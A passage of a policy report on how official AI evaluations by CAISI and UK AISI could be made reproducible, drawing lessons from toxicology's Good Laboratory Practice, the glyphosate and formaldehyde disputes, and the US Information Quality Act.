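The 435 tasks on which the models agree tell us nothing about which is better. The difference comes entirely from the other 65, which split 45 to 20. With b and c for those two numbers and n for the total, the margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.96 × √(65 − 1.25) / 500 ≈ 0.031

The difference is still 5 points, but the margin has shrunk to 3.1. The range is now 1.9 to 8.1, so Opus 4.6 is ahead. The independent calculation in effect assumes that the models disagree on about 180 tasks, and fewer than about 164 disagreements would be enough to separate them. CAISI has not published task-by-task results for this comparison, so an outsider can only use the wider margin.

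Both calculations treat the 500 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, which may not be what the evaluator wants. NIST AI 800-3, the February 2026 report on statistical models, separates "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in the test) from "generalized accuracy" (performance across all similar questions). NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

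The distinction also determines how much repeating a test helps. Suppose that about 30% of the variance in the results of the model that scored 79% comes from inconsistency on the same task, and the rest from differences between tasks. Running the benchmark five times instead of once cuts the standard error of benchmark accuracy from 1.0 point to about 0.45. The standard error of generalized accuracy falls only from 1.8 points to 1.6, because repeating the same 500 tasks adds little information about tasks outside the set.

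Two tests can produce the same average score but differ a lot in how much results vary between attempts at the same question and between questions. NIST tested 22 models and found that a set of them averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, these models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their results varied more between questions. If an evaluator saves only the average, nobody can recover this information later.

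### What NIST asks evaluators to report

CAISI released a draft of its main guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers automated benchmark tests, from choosing benchmarks to reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI wants evaluators to document what they are trying to measure, how people will use the results, and whether each benchmark measures the capability directly or only stands in for it. CAISI also warns about internet access and reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering), which can inflate scores. Evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and not claim more than the benchmark covers.

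This is sensible advice, but CAISI has followed it unevenly. It gave standard errors for GLM-5.2's benchmark scores, but three months after the draft came out it gave none for V4 Pro's.

NIST AI 800-3 also recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. One benefit is that such a model estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. This may be because different questions are hard for people and for AI models, but an unexpected estimate can also help a reviewer find a faulty question.

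Researchers at Princeton called for more attention to consistency in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and uses twelve measures of reliability. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 can have the same average score as one that solves a different 60 each time, and anyone buying the agent would want to know which kind it is.

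The newest draft, SP 2400-801, concerns uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI help than without it. NIST published it on 24 November 2026 as *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" means super intelligence) and will take comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Because these studies involve people, another team would also need to know who took part, how the researchers assigned them to groups, what training and other help each group had, and whether the AI model changed during the study. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, took four kinds of validity from established experimental practice and added a fifth principle covering transparency and repeatability. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs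 for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners and list versioned evaluation infrastructure among the emerging solutions, which should let a later team restore the set-up as it stood on a given date.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote STREAM, a standard for AI developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts. It is narrower than NIST's guidance but easier to use as a checklist. Under STREAM, developers should identify the exact model version and the safeguards in force, describe the questions and the grading, give the number of runs and the uncertainty, and compare the model with human performance. They should also explain what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out. This explanation matters a lot for official evaluations, where readers often learn the score and the conclusion but not the rule that connects them. NIST's guidance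 is stronger on statistics. STREAM is meant to let readers judge how rigorous a test was, and repeating the test also requires the code and full settings.

These recording requirements fit benchmarks better than they fit the tests that currently cause the most alarm. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or long tasks in which an agent uses tools. For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other protocols. But Smith reports that the NIST draft describes automated benchmarks as most suitable for structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and a simulated attack lasting 15 hours fits that description poorly.

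### What shared software settles

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, creates much of the record automatically. An evaluator writes the tasks, the agent and the grader as code, and Inspect logs each run's settings, messages, token counts and scores. Two teams that run the same code on the same version of Inspect will have the same prompts, agent and grading rules, which removes many accidental differences.

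Teams using the same software can still get different results if the developer has changed the model behind the API, or if one team chose a larger budget or spent longer looking for a good prompt. Sharing software doesn't give outsiders access to private tasks, and logs help only the people who can see them, which for V4 Pro means CAISI. Teams that share software also share its bugs. If Inspect mishandled one model's tool calls, UK AISI and CAISI could both underrate that model, and their agreement would wrongly appear to confirm the result.

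UK AISI has also released optstop, an open-source tool that it describes as continuing tests where uncertainty is high and stopping them where estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but it makes the number of attempts depend on the results so far. The standard formulas assume that this number is fixed in advance, so a team that uses such a tool should record the stopping rule along with the final count.

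### The setup error in Zero Energy

UK AISI's Zero Energy test illustrates why testers should record their mistakes. The test uses a simulated office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem halted its twelfth, which is why UK AISI refers to "every completed run". Leaving out the halted run seems fair, and because the institute disclosed it, a reader who disagrees can use 11 out of 12 instead. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row do not prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in 20.

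The time of a little over five hours that headlines reported for GPT-6.2 Astra was from its fastest run, which cost an estimated $50. Constantin gives the median as 15.4 hours and $168, each about three times as high. The model and the network were the same, so the difference is a fair indication of how much one agent's results can vary between runs.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the extra access from the setup error did not include login credentials, but the institute says the models effectively began from a position of assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a hardened network once inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in.

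This bears directly on OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which UK AISI said its result supports. One of the criteria for it is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. Yet an attack that begins with a foothold lacks part of what "end-to-end" would normally cover. The comparison between models holds up better. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, it still failed every time, so the extra access was not enough on its own. (UK AISI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.)

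If UK AISI had not noticed or disclosed the error, another laboratory might have built the network as the designers intended, seen the models fail more often, and concluded that the original result was wrong. Because the error is on record, that laboratory would know to test both starting points. Thesis9 reports that UK AISI plans to test both in the next version, starting once from outside the network and once from an existing foothold.

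### When the model is gone

Outsiders could not rerun this test even with better records. UK AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November with tighter safeguards and, as Thesis9 reports, reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. If someone tests the public model and gets a lower score, the safeguards may be the only reason.

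Other models become unavailable. Developers retire old versions, and a government can force a withdrawal. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for more than two weeks, during which outsiders could not rerun anything on the model in dispute. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That keeps a rerun possible in principle but does not give outside testers access.

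A testing body can prepare for a model's withdrawal while it still has access. If it saves complete transcripts, others can later regrade the answers and look for cheating or setup errors. It can also run the same test on a model with public weights and publish that score beside the main one. Years later, another team could rerun the open model to check that it had rebuilt the test correctly. That team would still have to rely on the transcripts for the withdrawn model's behaviour, and it could not find out how that model would have done with a corrected setup or a larger budget.

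## How toxicology made tests auditable, and why its assessments are still disputed

Saved transcripts are useful only if they are accurate and complete. Toxicologists learned this about their own records in the 1970s, when the largest private testing laboratory in the United States turned out to be inventing data. The rules that followed let an inspector trace a number in a safety report back to the animal it came from. They have done much less to settle disputes about which chemicals are dangerous, and an AI testing body that copied them could expect the same result.

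### The fraud at Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35% to 40% of all tests by private American laboratories. Its customers sent the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as evidence that their products were safe.

IBT's two-year rat studies of PCBs for Monsanto, its largest customer, show how bad the work could be. PCBs are industrial chemicals that had turned up in wildlife and people around the world. Wild rats got into the animal rooms and chewed the feet of the caged rats. Some dead rats rotted until no tissue was left to examine, and staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. A former assistant testified that his supervisor made up weights for animals nobody had weighed. In 1975 a Monsanto manager objected to a draft that called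 one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic", and IBT changed the wording to "does not appear to be carcinogenic".

Anyone who asks for the original weighing sheets can detect invented weights. The change of wording is harder to detect, because a sentence can mislead even when the data are flawless.

The FDA found inconsistent data in an IBT study in 1976, and in 1983 a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of fraud. One report central to the case described a 24-month study of an antibacterial soap ingredient, but many of the animals had been in the study for much less time. EPA had approved some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of them then needed lengthy retesting. ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry's influence on research, estimates that the fraud cast doubt on the safety of 15% of pesticides used in the United States. Research Quality Association's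 *USA Population Safety at Risk* reports that a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other companies.

### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA responded in December 1978 with the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) regulations, and the EPA later issued similar ones. They work roughly as follows:

1. Before the study starts, the laboratory writes a protocol that sets out the purpose, the animals, the doses, the measurements and the planned statistics. Any later change needs a reason, a date and a signature.
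2. One named study director is responsible for the whole study.
3. Staff record each observation as they make it, then sign and date it. A correction must leave the original entry readable.
4. A quality assurance unit, whose members have no part in the study, inspects the work in progress and compares the final report with the raw data.
5. The laboratory archives the protocol, the raw data, the preserved tissue and the report.
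6. Government inspectors can visit, pick a study and try to reconstruct it. The FDA will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses inspection, and it can disqualify a laboratory that seriously breaks the rules. Lying to the government can also lead to prosecution.

Under these rules, IBT's supervisor would have had to forge a signed and dated sheet for every missing weighing and get the forgeries past colleagues with no stake in the study. Fraud takes more work under GLP and is easier to detect, but it is still possible. In 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories, a Texas company, over allegedly false pesticide data. Craven became the first chemical testing laboratory to face charges in the United States since the FDA wrote its rules.

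A laboratory can comply fully with GLP and keep immaculate records, yet still run a badly designed experiment. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 58 GLP Guide* explains that GLP lets regulators reconstruct and reanalyse a study but does not guarantee that the science is correct.

### Standard tests and shared data

Test guidelines deal with part of that problem by standardising the experiment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes them for many kinds of chemical test. Its guideline for cancer studies calls for three dose groups and an untreated control group, each with at least 50 animals of each sex. A rat study normally lasts two years.

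In 1981 the OECD decided that if a laboratory in one member country follows both the test guidelines and GLP, the other members must accept its data. This system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, spares companies from repeating the same expensive animal study for each government. Countries must accept the data, but each still makes its own assessment, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions from the same study.

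One reason toxicology assessments are still disputed is that a test on 50 animals cannot reliably reveal a small risk. If a chemical gives each animal a probability p of developing a tumour, the chance of seeing none in 50 animals is (1 − p)^50. This falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. A test that finds no tumours is therefore compatible with a risk of more than one in 20, which would be catastrophic in a human population. Toxicologists compensate by giving animals much higher doses than people receive. They then have to infer the risk at low doses and in humans, and keeping good records doesn't show which method of inference is right.

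### Glyphosate

Many such studies have tested glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC found limited evidence in people, mainly for non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system), and sufficient evidence in rodents. The EPA has concluded that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

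The two bodies used different evidence. IARC relies on publicly available studies, while the EPA also uses unpublished studies that manufacturers submit, which generally follow GLP. IARC also gave more attention to the weedkillers farmers spray, which contain other ingredients besides glyphosate. The EPA concentrated on glyphosate itself, although *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reports that the agency's current review will also cover the full products.

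IARC and the regulators also asked different questions. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer under some conditions. Regulators have to judge risk, which is how likely harm is at the exposures people actually have. A large rat study from Italy's Ramazzini Institute, *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate* (2025), illustrates the difference. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, the blogger Health Nerd (2026) points out that the cancers appeared mostly at a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 75-kilogram adult, that would be 3.75 grams a day, far more than anyone gets from residues in food. The result could therefore support a hazard finding while implying little about the risk from food.

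But the distinction does not explain the whole dispute, because "not likely to be carcinogenic" is also a claim about hazard. Experts disagree even about the same rodents. A 2015 review led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim covered 14 rodent studies and found no evidence that glyphosate caused cancer. Portier (2020) reanalysed 13 studies, many of them the same ones, and reported 37 statistically significant tumour findings. (Both sides had ties to the dispute: one of Greim's co-authors worked for Monsanto, and Portier has been an expert for people suing it.)

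An assessment's conclusion can depend heavily on the statistical test. Suppose that four groups of 50 rats receive no dose, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and that 0, 1, 2 and 4 of them develop a certain tumour. Comparing the high-dose group with the untreated one gives a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A trend test, which asks whether tumours increase steadily with dose, gives about 0.02. The trend test uses more of the data and seems the better choice here. But a pathologist examines many organs, and running 20 tests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm. GLP ensures that both sides have the same tumour counts, so they can argue openly about how to analyse them.

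In November 2026 the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) released three reviews of the glyphosate evidence. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) reports that they found a "positive association" between glyphosate weedkillers and blood and lymph cancers. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, presents the reviews as a rebuke to the EPA and argues that the two agencies used the same evidence but different protocols. Health Nerd reads the human data as showing no effect, because the two studies that NIEHS rated highest found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. NIEHS's own wording falls between these two readings, saying that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" but that the effects were generally small and did not appear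 in every study. This is a weaker claim than IARC's "probably" but a stronger one than the EPA's "not likely".

NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that outside experts commented on the plans for those reviews before the team finalised them. The plans originally included a formal rating of how strong the evidence was, but NIEHS later dropped that step and turned the work into journal articles. Because the protocol was published, readers know that the rating is missing, even though they don't know what it would have been.

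According to E&E News' *Lee Zeldin says he won’t influence EPA’s glyphosate review* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the EPA had to re-evaluate whether glyphosate causes cancer. The Center for Biological Diversity attributes the ruling partly to the agency's departures from its own cancer guidelines. The EPA expects to finish its new assessment in early 2027. In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Monsanto v. Durnell* by seven votes to two. According to Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, people can't sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA approved the label without one. An official assessment that scientists still dispute can now determine whether someone with cancer can bring that claim.

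### The retracted review

For 25 years, many readers learned about the industry's glyphosate data from a review article. Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published it in 2000 and concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017, a lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested that the company write a new paper and outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

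The journal retracted the review in November 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the editor, Martin van den Berg, mainly objected to the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unnamed co-writers. He also found that the authors had based their conclusion about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed. According to Nestle (2026), the retraction notice added that Monsanto may have made undisclosed payments to the authors.

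Sixty-six scientists want the retraction reversed. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, the review disclosed that it lacked them, and later assessments with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. They also note that Williams's college investigated the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found no evidence for it. Ten of the 66 report recent work or legal involvement connected with glyphosate. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the review's acknowledgments made the company's role clear.

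The critics are right that the retraction does not show that the review's conclusion is false. But readers trusted it partly because three outside scientists had apparently weighed the evidence and written it up, and the email gives good reason to doubt that they did. GLP could not have helped, because it applies to laboratory studies, not to the articles that summarise them.

The correction was also slow. The evidence had been public for eight years, but Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that he had received no complaint until two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, wrote to the journal in July 2025. The investigation then took a month. The EPA says its new assessment will not rely on the review, as The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports.

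### Do laboratory rules favour industry?

GLP requires archives, inspections and specialist staff, which companies can afford and university laboratories usually can't. If regulators treat compliance as a sign of quality, industry studies will tend to outrank academic ones, even when the academic studies use a more sensitive method. ENSSER also complains that governments could have set up an independent testing system after the IBT scandal, but instead left companies to commission the tests and added a layer of quality management.

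The best-known dispute is over bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. In 2008 a draft FDA assessment relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies done under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) and gave little weight to a large academic literature. The agency's own scientific advisers criticised how it chose the studies.

The usual reply is that academic studies often use few animals and that regulators often can't get the raw data. Companies have an obvious financial motive to cheat, and IBT shows why they need inspection. That strongly supports imposing GLP on companies, but it gives little reason to ignore everyone else's studies. Compliance shows that a report probably matches the laboratory's records, not that the experiment suits the question, and a regulator can judge the two separately. An academic team that publishes its protocol and raw data also provides much of what an inspector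 would look for.

### Formaldehyde

The EPA tried to fix the next stage, in which officials draw one conclusion from many studies, through its long effort to assess formaldehyde, a gas given off by many wood products. The assessment was part of the agency's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which estimates the toxicity of chemicals for other regulators to use. These estimates can cost an industry a lot of money, which is why a manufacturer later petitioned the EPA to correct its estimate for chloroprene.

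In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the EPA's draft formaldehyde assessment did not clearly explain how the agency had searched for studies, judged their quality or weighed them against each other. The committee accepted that formaldehyde can cause cancers of the nose and throat, but thought the EPA had argued poorly that it also causes leukaemia.

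IRIS then moved to systematic review, in which assessors set out in advance how they will search for and select studies, then grade each study against stated criteria. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety* reports that the EPA completed a revised draft of its formaldehyde assessment in 2017, but that the draft stayed in internal review. The final assessment came out in August 2024, 13 years after the criticism, and concluded that inhaling formaldehyde causes cancer in humans, including leukaemia.

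Another part of the EPA used the IRIS work in a January 2025 risk evaluation, which found that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk to health. In December 2025, under a new administration, the agency issued a draft that kept this finding but rejected the IRIS cancer value. According to National Law Review, this appears to be the first time the EPA's toxic chemicals office has clearly acknowledged that an IRIS value fell short of the law's scientific standards.

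The IRIS value is a "unit risk", which treats cancer risk as proportional to exposure:

extra lifetime risk = unit risk × average concentration

If the unit risk were 1 in 100,000 per microgram per cubic metre, breathing 10 micrograms per cubic metre for a lifetime would add a risk of 1 in 10,000, and no level above zero would be completely safe. The December draft instead starts from 0.3 parts per million, or about 370 micrograms per cubic metre, and focuses on the effects of short-term exposure. That is 37 times the level in the example, so an assessor who considered a tenfold safety margin sufficient would not be concerned. Assessors can therefore reach different conclusions about the same air because they make different assumptions about low doses.

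EPA says that the change follows the advice of its peer reviewers, and the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, agrees. The UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment objects that the new approach would "severely underestimate" the risk to people. Comments closed on 2 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift in Regulatory Priorities*, and in September EPA still described the document as a draft. The better methods did not protect the 2024 assessment from reversal, but they do let critics identify the step that the agency now wants to change, which would have been much harder with the 2011 draft.

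### What an AI testing body could borrow

Much of GLP would transfer easily to AI evaluation. A dated protocol lodged with an outside body would let CAISI prove it had chosen its benchmarks before testing a model. The protocol could also fix the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the results to be shown in the main chart. An independent quality unit would compare the report with the logs before publication. Such a unit would probably have asked about DeepSeek V4 Pro's odd standard error on SWE-Bench Verified.

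Archiving AI evaluations should be easier than archiving toxicology studies, because Inspect already saves the logs and transcripts don't degrade as biological specimens do. If the testing body gave an outsider a cryptographic hash of each log on the day of the run, the outsider could detect any later change to the log.

Inspection is harder to copy. Under GLP, governments mostly inspect private laboratories and can refuse their data. CAISI and UK AISI are parts of governments, so an outside body would have to inspect them, perhaps a public auditor or the other country's institute. Neither could easily disqualify a government's own testing body. The most realistic penalty may be a public report that the logs do not support the finding.

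The two institutes could also accept each other's data without adopting each other's conclusions, as OECD countries do. But the OECD can publish its guidelines because doing so doesn't change how a rat responds to a chemical, whereas developers can train a model on published tasks. A shared AI standard would therefore have to publish the procedure but keep some of the tasks private.

None of this would settle whether CAISI picked the right tests. Even if it had run all nine benchmarks flawlessly, critics would still ask why three of them accounted for so much of V4 Pro's deficit. Nor would it settle what a result implies about harm. UK AISI's Zero Energy test, with safeguards off and no active defenders, is close to a hazard finding, because it shows what the models can do under favourable conditions. An estimate of risk would also need to cover who can get such a model, how well the public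 safeguards hold and how quickly a real company would notice the attack. Agencies should specify whether an official evaluation is a hazard finding or a risk estimate.

If CAISI or UK AISI adopted such rules, they would also face a new form of the complaint about industry studies. Officials could come to dismiss outside work because it lacks the approved paperwork. For example, they might dismiss the essay *How far behind are open models?*, although its public data and code make its central estimate easier to check than CAISI's.

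## US information quality rules and the evaluations they cover

A general US law on the quality of government information already applies to NIST and covers much of what CAISI publishes. For the most important information, OMB's rules under the law call for enough openness for an outsider to redo the analysis, which is roughly what critics of the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation wanted. But NIST says it publishes nothing in that category, so in practice CAISI's evaluations have to meet only the basic requirements.

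### The Act and its guidelines

Congress passed the Information Quality Act in December 2000 as a rider to a spending bill, without hearings, according to *Information Quality Act*, an overview from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which studies how federal agencies work. The Act is short and leaves the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies. The Act required OMB to issue guidelines. Each agency then had to write its own version, give affected people a way to seek corrections, and report complaints to OMB.

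The guidelines that OMB issued in 2002 treat quality as a combination of utility, objectivity and integrity:

- Utility is how useful the information is to its intended users, including the public.
- Objectivity covers both presentation and substance. An agency must present information accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, in its proper context. The information itself must also be accurate, reliable and unbiased, which for scientific work means using sound statistical and research methods.
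- Integrity means security against unauthorised access or changes. It has nothing to do with the authors' honesty.

Most complaints about the V4 Pro evaluation concern objectivity. CAISI charted only the suite tests on which V4 Pro lagged, which raises a question of presentation, and its weighting of the benchmarks raises a question of substance. It would be a failure of integrity if someone had tampered with the logs.

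Vought (2019) updated OMB's advice in memorandum M-19-15, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*. He told agencies to release the computer code behind their analyses where law and policy allow. He wrote that reproducibility for machine learning results requires at least transparency about the methods, design parameters, algorithms and assumptions. The memorandum also applies the guidelines to any AI system that an agency uses to create information it publishes, which would include an AI model that grades the answers in an official evaluation.

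In Inside Climate News' *How a New White House Memo Could Undermine Science in U.S. Policy*, Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that the White House had not consulted scientists or analysed the costs. OMB later answered agencies' questions in *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), which stressed that agencies have discretion over how they apply these rules.

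### Classifying the V4 Pro evaluation

How much CAISI must disclose about an evaluation depends on how the rules classify it. For V4 Pro, the answers look like this:

| Question | Answer for V4 Pro | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did NIST disseminate it? | Yes | Fairly firm, despite a broad NIST exclusion |
| Is it influential? | Probably not yet | Judgement |
| Is it a scientific assessment? | The eight-month estimate probably is | Judgement |
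| Is it highly influential? | Yes, if it is influential at all | Judgement, but an easy one |
| Does an exemption apply? | Probably not | Judgement |

An agency disseminates information when it initiates or sponsors the distribution of that information to the public. Publishing CAISI's findings on NIST's website seems to qualify. However, NIST's guidelines exclude "findings, reports, and other materials" that its employees publish, along with scholarly papers and research code. Read literally, this exclusion would exempt nearly everything CAISI writes.

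More plausibly, the exclusion protects scientists who publish their own research. OMB's peer review rules have a similar exclusion, which ACUS explains covers only research that does not represent the agency's views and carries a disclaimer saying so. The V4 Pro page has no disclaimer and presents its conclusions as CAISI's own. NIST also described the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as a response to the White House's instruction to assess Chinese models.

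The rules' more important exclusions are press releases, letters to individual companies and information that agencies share only with each other. A press release in which the Commerce Secretary declares that "American AI dominates" is exempt, even if the evaluation it announces is covered. Findings that CAISI reports informally to the White House are also exempt, so the Act covers less of CAISI's work as it publishes less.

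### Is it influential?

OMB counts information as influential if the agency can reasonably determine that it has or will have "a clear and substantial impact" on important public policies or private sector decisions. For policy decisions, the test in Vought's memorandum is whether the information is "a principal basis" for a federal official's decision. Information meets that test if, without it, the decision would be difficult to reach or would lose its scientific support.

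If the Commerce Department tightened controls on AI chips to preserve an eight-month US lead over Chinese models, the V4 Pro estimate would be a principal basis for the rule. But an agency that banned DeepSeek's app from its phones out of concern for users' data wouldn't need the estimate to justify the ban. Any link between the V4 Pro evaluation and a particular federal decision is still an inference, so the evaluation probably isn't influential yet under this test.

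It is harder to tell whether an evaluation counts as influential because of its effect on private decisions. The Department of the Interior's *What is Influential and Highly Influential?* looks at how many parties the information affects and how strongly. If the impact is broad but mild, or severe but narrow, the information is probably not influential. Many companies might consider using V4 Pro, but they can download and test it themselves, so CAISI's score may have only a mild effect on each. An official evaluation of a closed model that outsiders couldn't test as thoroughly would be more likely to count as influential. NIST's formal definition of influential information includes private decisions, but the test it gives its program managers quotes only the passage about federal decisions.

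The classification can also change after publication. OMB gives the example of five studies that nobody expected to have much impact when two agencies released them. If one of the agencies wants to base a far-reaching regulation on them two years later, it must first check whether they meet the standard for influential information. By the same logic, Commerce's export control bureau would have to check whether outsiders could reproduce the V4 Pro estimate before relying on it in a new rule, whatever NIST had decided in May.

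### Assessments and exemptions

A scientific assessment evaluates a body of scientific or technical knowledge, usually by combining several kinds of data, models and assumptions. NIST's examples include technology assessments and hazard determinations. A table of benchmark scores looks more like raw data. The eight-month estimate fits the definition better because CAISI combined many results using a statistical model and weights it chose. The new measurement is only one input to the estimate, which weakens the objection that CAISI was reporting a new measurement and not evaluating existing knowledge.

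An influential assessment becomes highly influential if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year. That would happen if, for example, the report led 50,000 businesses to change their annual spending by an average of more than $10,000. An assessment also qualifies if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or has significant interagency interest. The V4 Pro estimate would easily meet this second test, because critics disputed it within weeks and CAISI chairs a task force that exists partly to pass such findings to national security agencies. Both tests apply only if the estimate is influential in the first place. If it is, the main consequence of meeting either test is a stricter form of peer review.

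The exemptions are mostly from peer review. One covers certain information about national security, foreign affairs or trade negotiations, if review would interfere with the need for secrecy or promptness. Secrecy is no reason to exempt a report that CAISI has put on the web. Promptness is a better argument, because a review lasting several months could leave the eight-month estimate out of date before it was published. Still, CAISI would have to explain why a comparison that relies heavily on mathematics and science questions is national security information. OMB also lets agencies temporarily waive the quality standards in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to homeland security. This waiver might cover a warning about a newly discovered attack, but it is unlikely to cover a general comparison of models.

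### What NIST has decided

NIST has not classified any AI evaluation as influential. It states in its guidelines that it does not currently produce influential scientific information and so has no agenda of forthcoming releases for peer review. It made almost the same statement in 2019, years before CAISI or its predecessor existed. The statement remained when NIST updated its guidelines page on 8 July 2026, two months after the V4 Pro evaluation.

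NIST's explanation is that it's a non-regulatory agency. This is a weak reason, because OMB's definition depends on what the information affects, not on whether the publisher writes regulations. An export rule has the same effect on a Chinese developer whether the numbers behind it come from NIST or from the bureau that wrote the rule. The US Geological Survey (USGS) isn't a regulator either, yet its *What are the OMB requirements for peer review of influential products?* describes a public agenda of its peer reviews. Vought also told agencies to identify the specific types of influential information they produce and set up a rigorous process for deciding whether other information is influential. NIST's guidelines list no such types and leave the decision to program managers.

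NIST may still be right about V4 Pro, even if its general reason is poor. The CAISI finding with the strongest evidence of influence is probably its June 2026 review of Anthropic's safeguards, because Commerce lifted the export controls on Claude Fable 5 soon afterwards. But the public learned of CAISI's opinion from Anthropic. If NIST did not disseminate the review, the Act doesn't apply to it, even if it influenced the decision.

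Some of NIST's rules apply whether or not a result is influential. Laboratory staff must keep notebooks from which others can retrieve the data. NIST also requires a quantitative statement of uncertainty with most of its measurement results, including those from applied research. CAISI gave no such statement for V4 Pro's individual benchmark scores or the eight-month lag. It seems to have fallen short of NIST's policy if a benchmark score is a measurement result, which is hard to deny at an agency that specialises in measurement.

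### The reproducibility standard

Influential information must be "capable of being substantially reproduced". For an analysis, this means a qualified outsider who applied identical methods to the same data would get similar results, within an acceptable margin. The margin is smaller for more important information. The agency must disclose enough for someone to repeat the analysis, but OMB does not require anyone to do so before publication.

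The standard doesn't specify an acceptable margin, but the V4 Pro evaluation suggests how to choose one. If an outsider repeated the calculation and got an overall score of 830 instead of 800, the lag would change by about two weeks, which few policies would depend on. A score of 980 would shrink the lag to about five months, within DeepSeek's own estimate. That discrepancy would be too large for a report whose main finding is the size of the lag.

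The V4 Pro estimate would fail the standard if it applied, because CAISI has not released the task-by-task results or the fitting code.

The standard is also more lenient about an agency's original data than about its analysis. Agencies can decide, after consulting scientists, which types of data others should be able to reproduce. CAISI could argue that outsiders need to be able to recalculate the score of 800 but not to rerun the unreleased or less restricted models behind some of its comparisons. Meeting the standard doesn't show that a finding is correct, because OMB rejected a suggestion that other researchers should have to confirm influential results. OMB reasoned that an agency's analysis is often the only one on its subject.

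OMB values error correction, but thinks the more important benefit of transparency is letting the public find out how much a result depends on the agency's choices. For V4 Pro, people could change the weight given to hacking or abstract reasoning and see the effect on the eight-month figure.

### When the data must stay private

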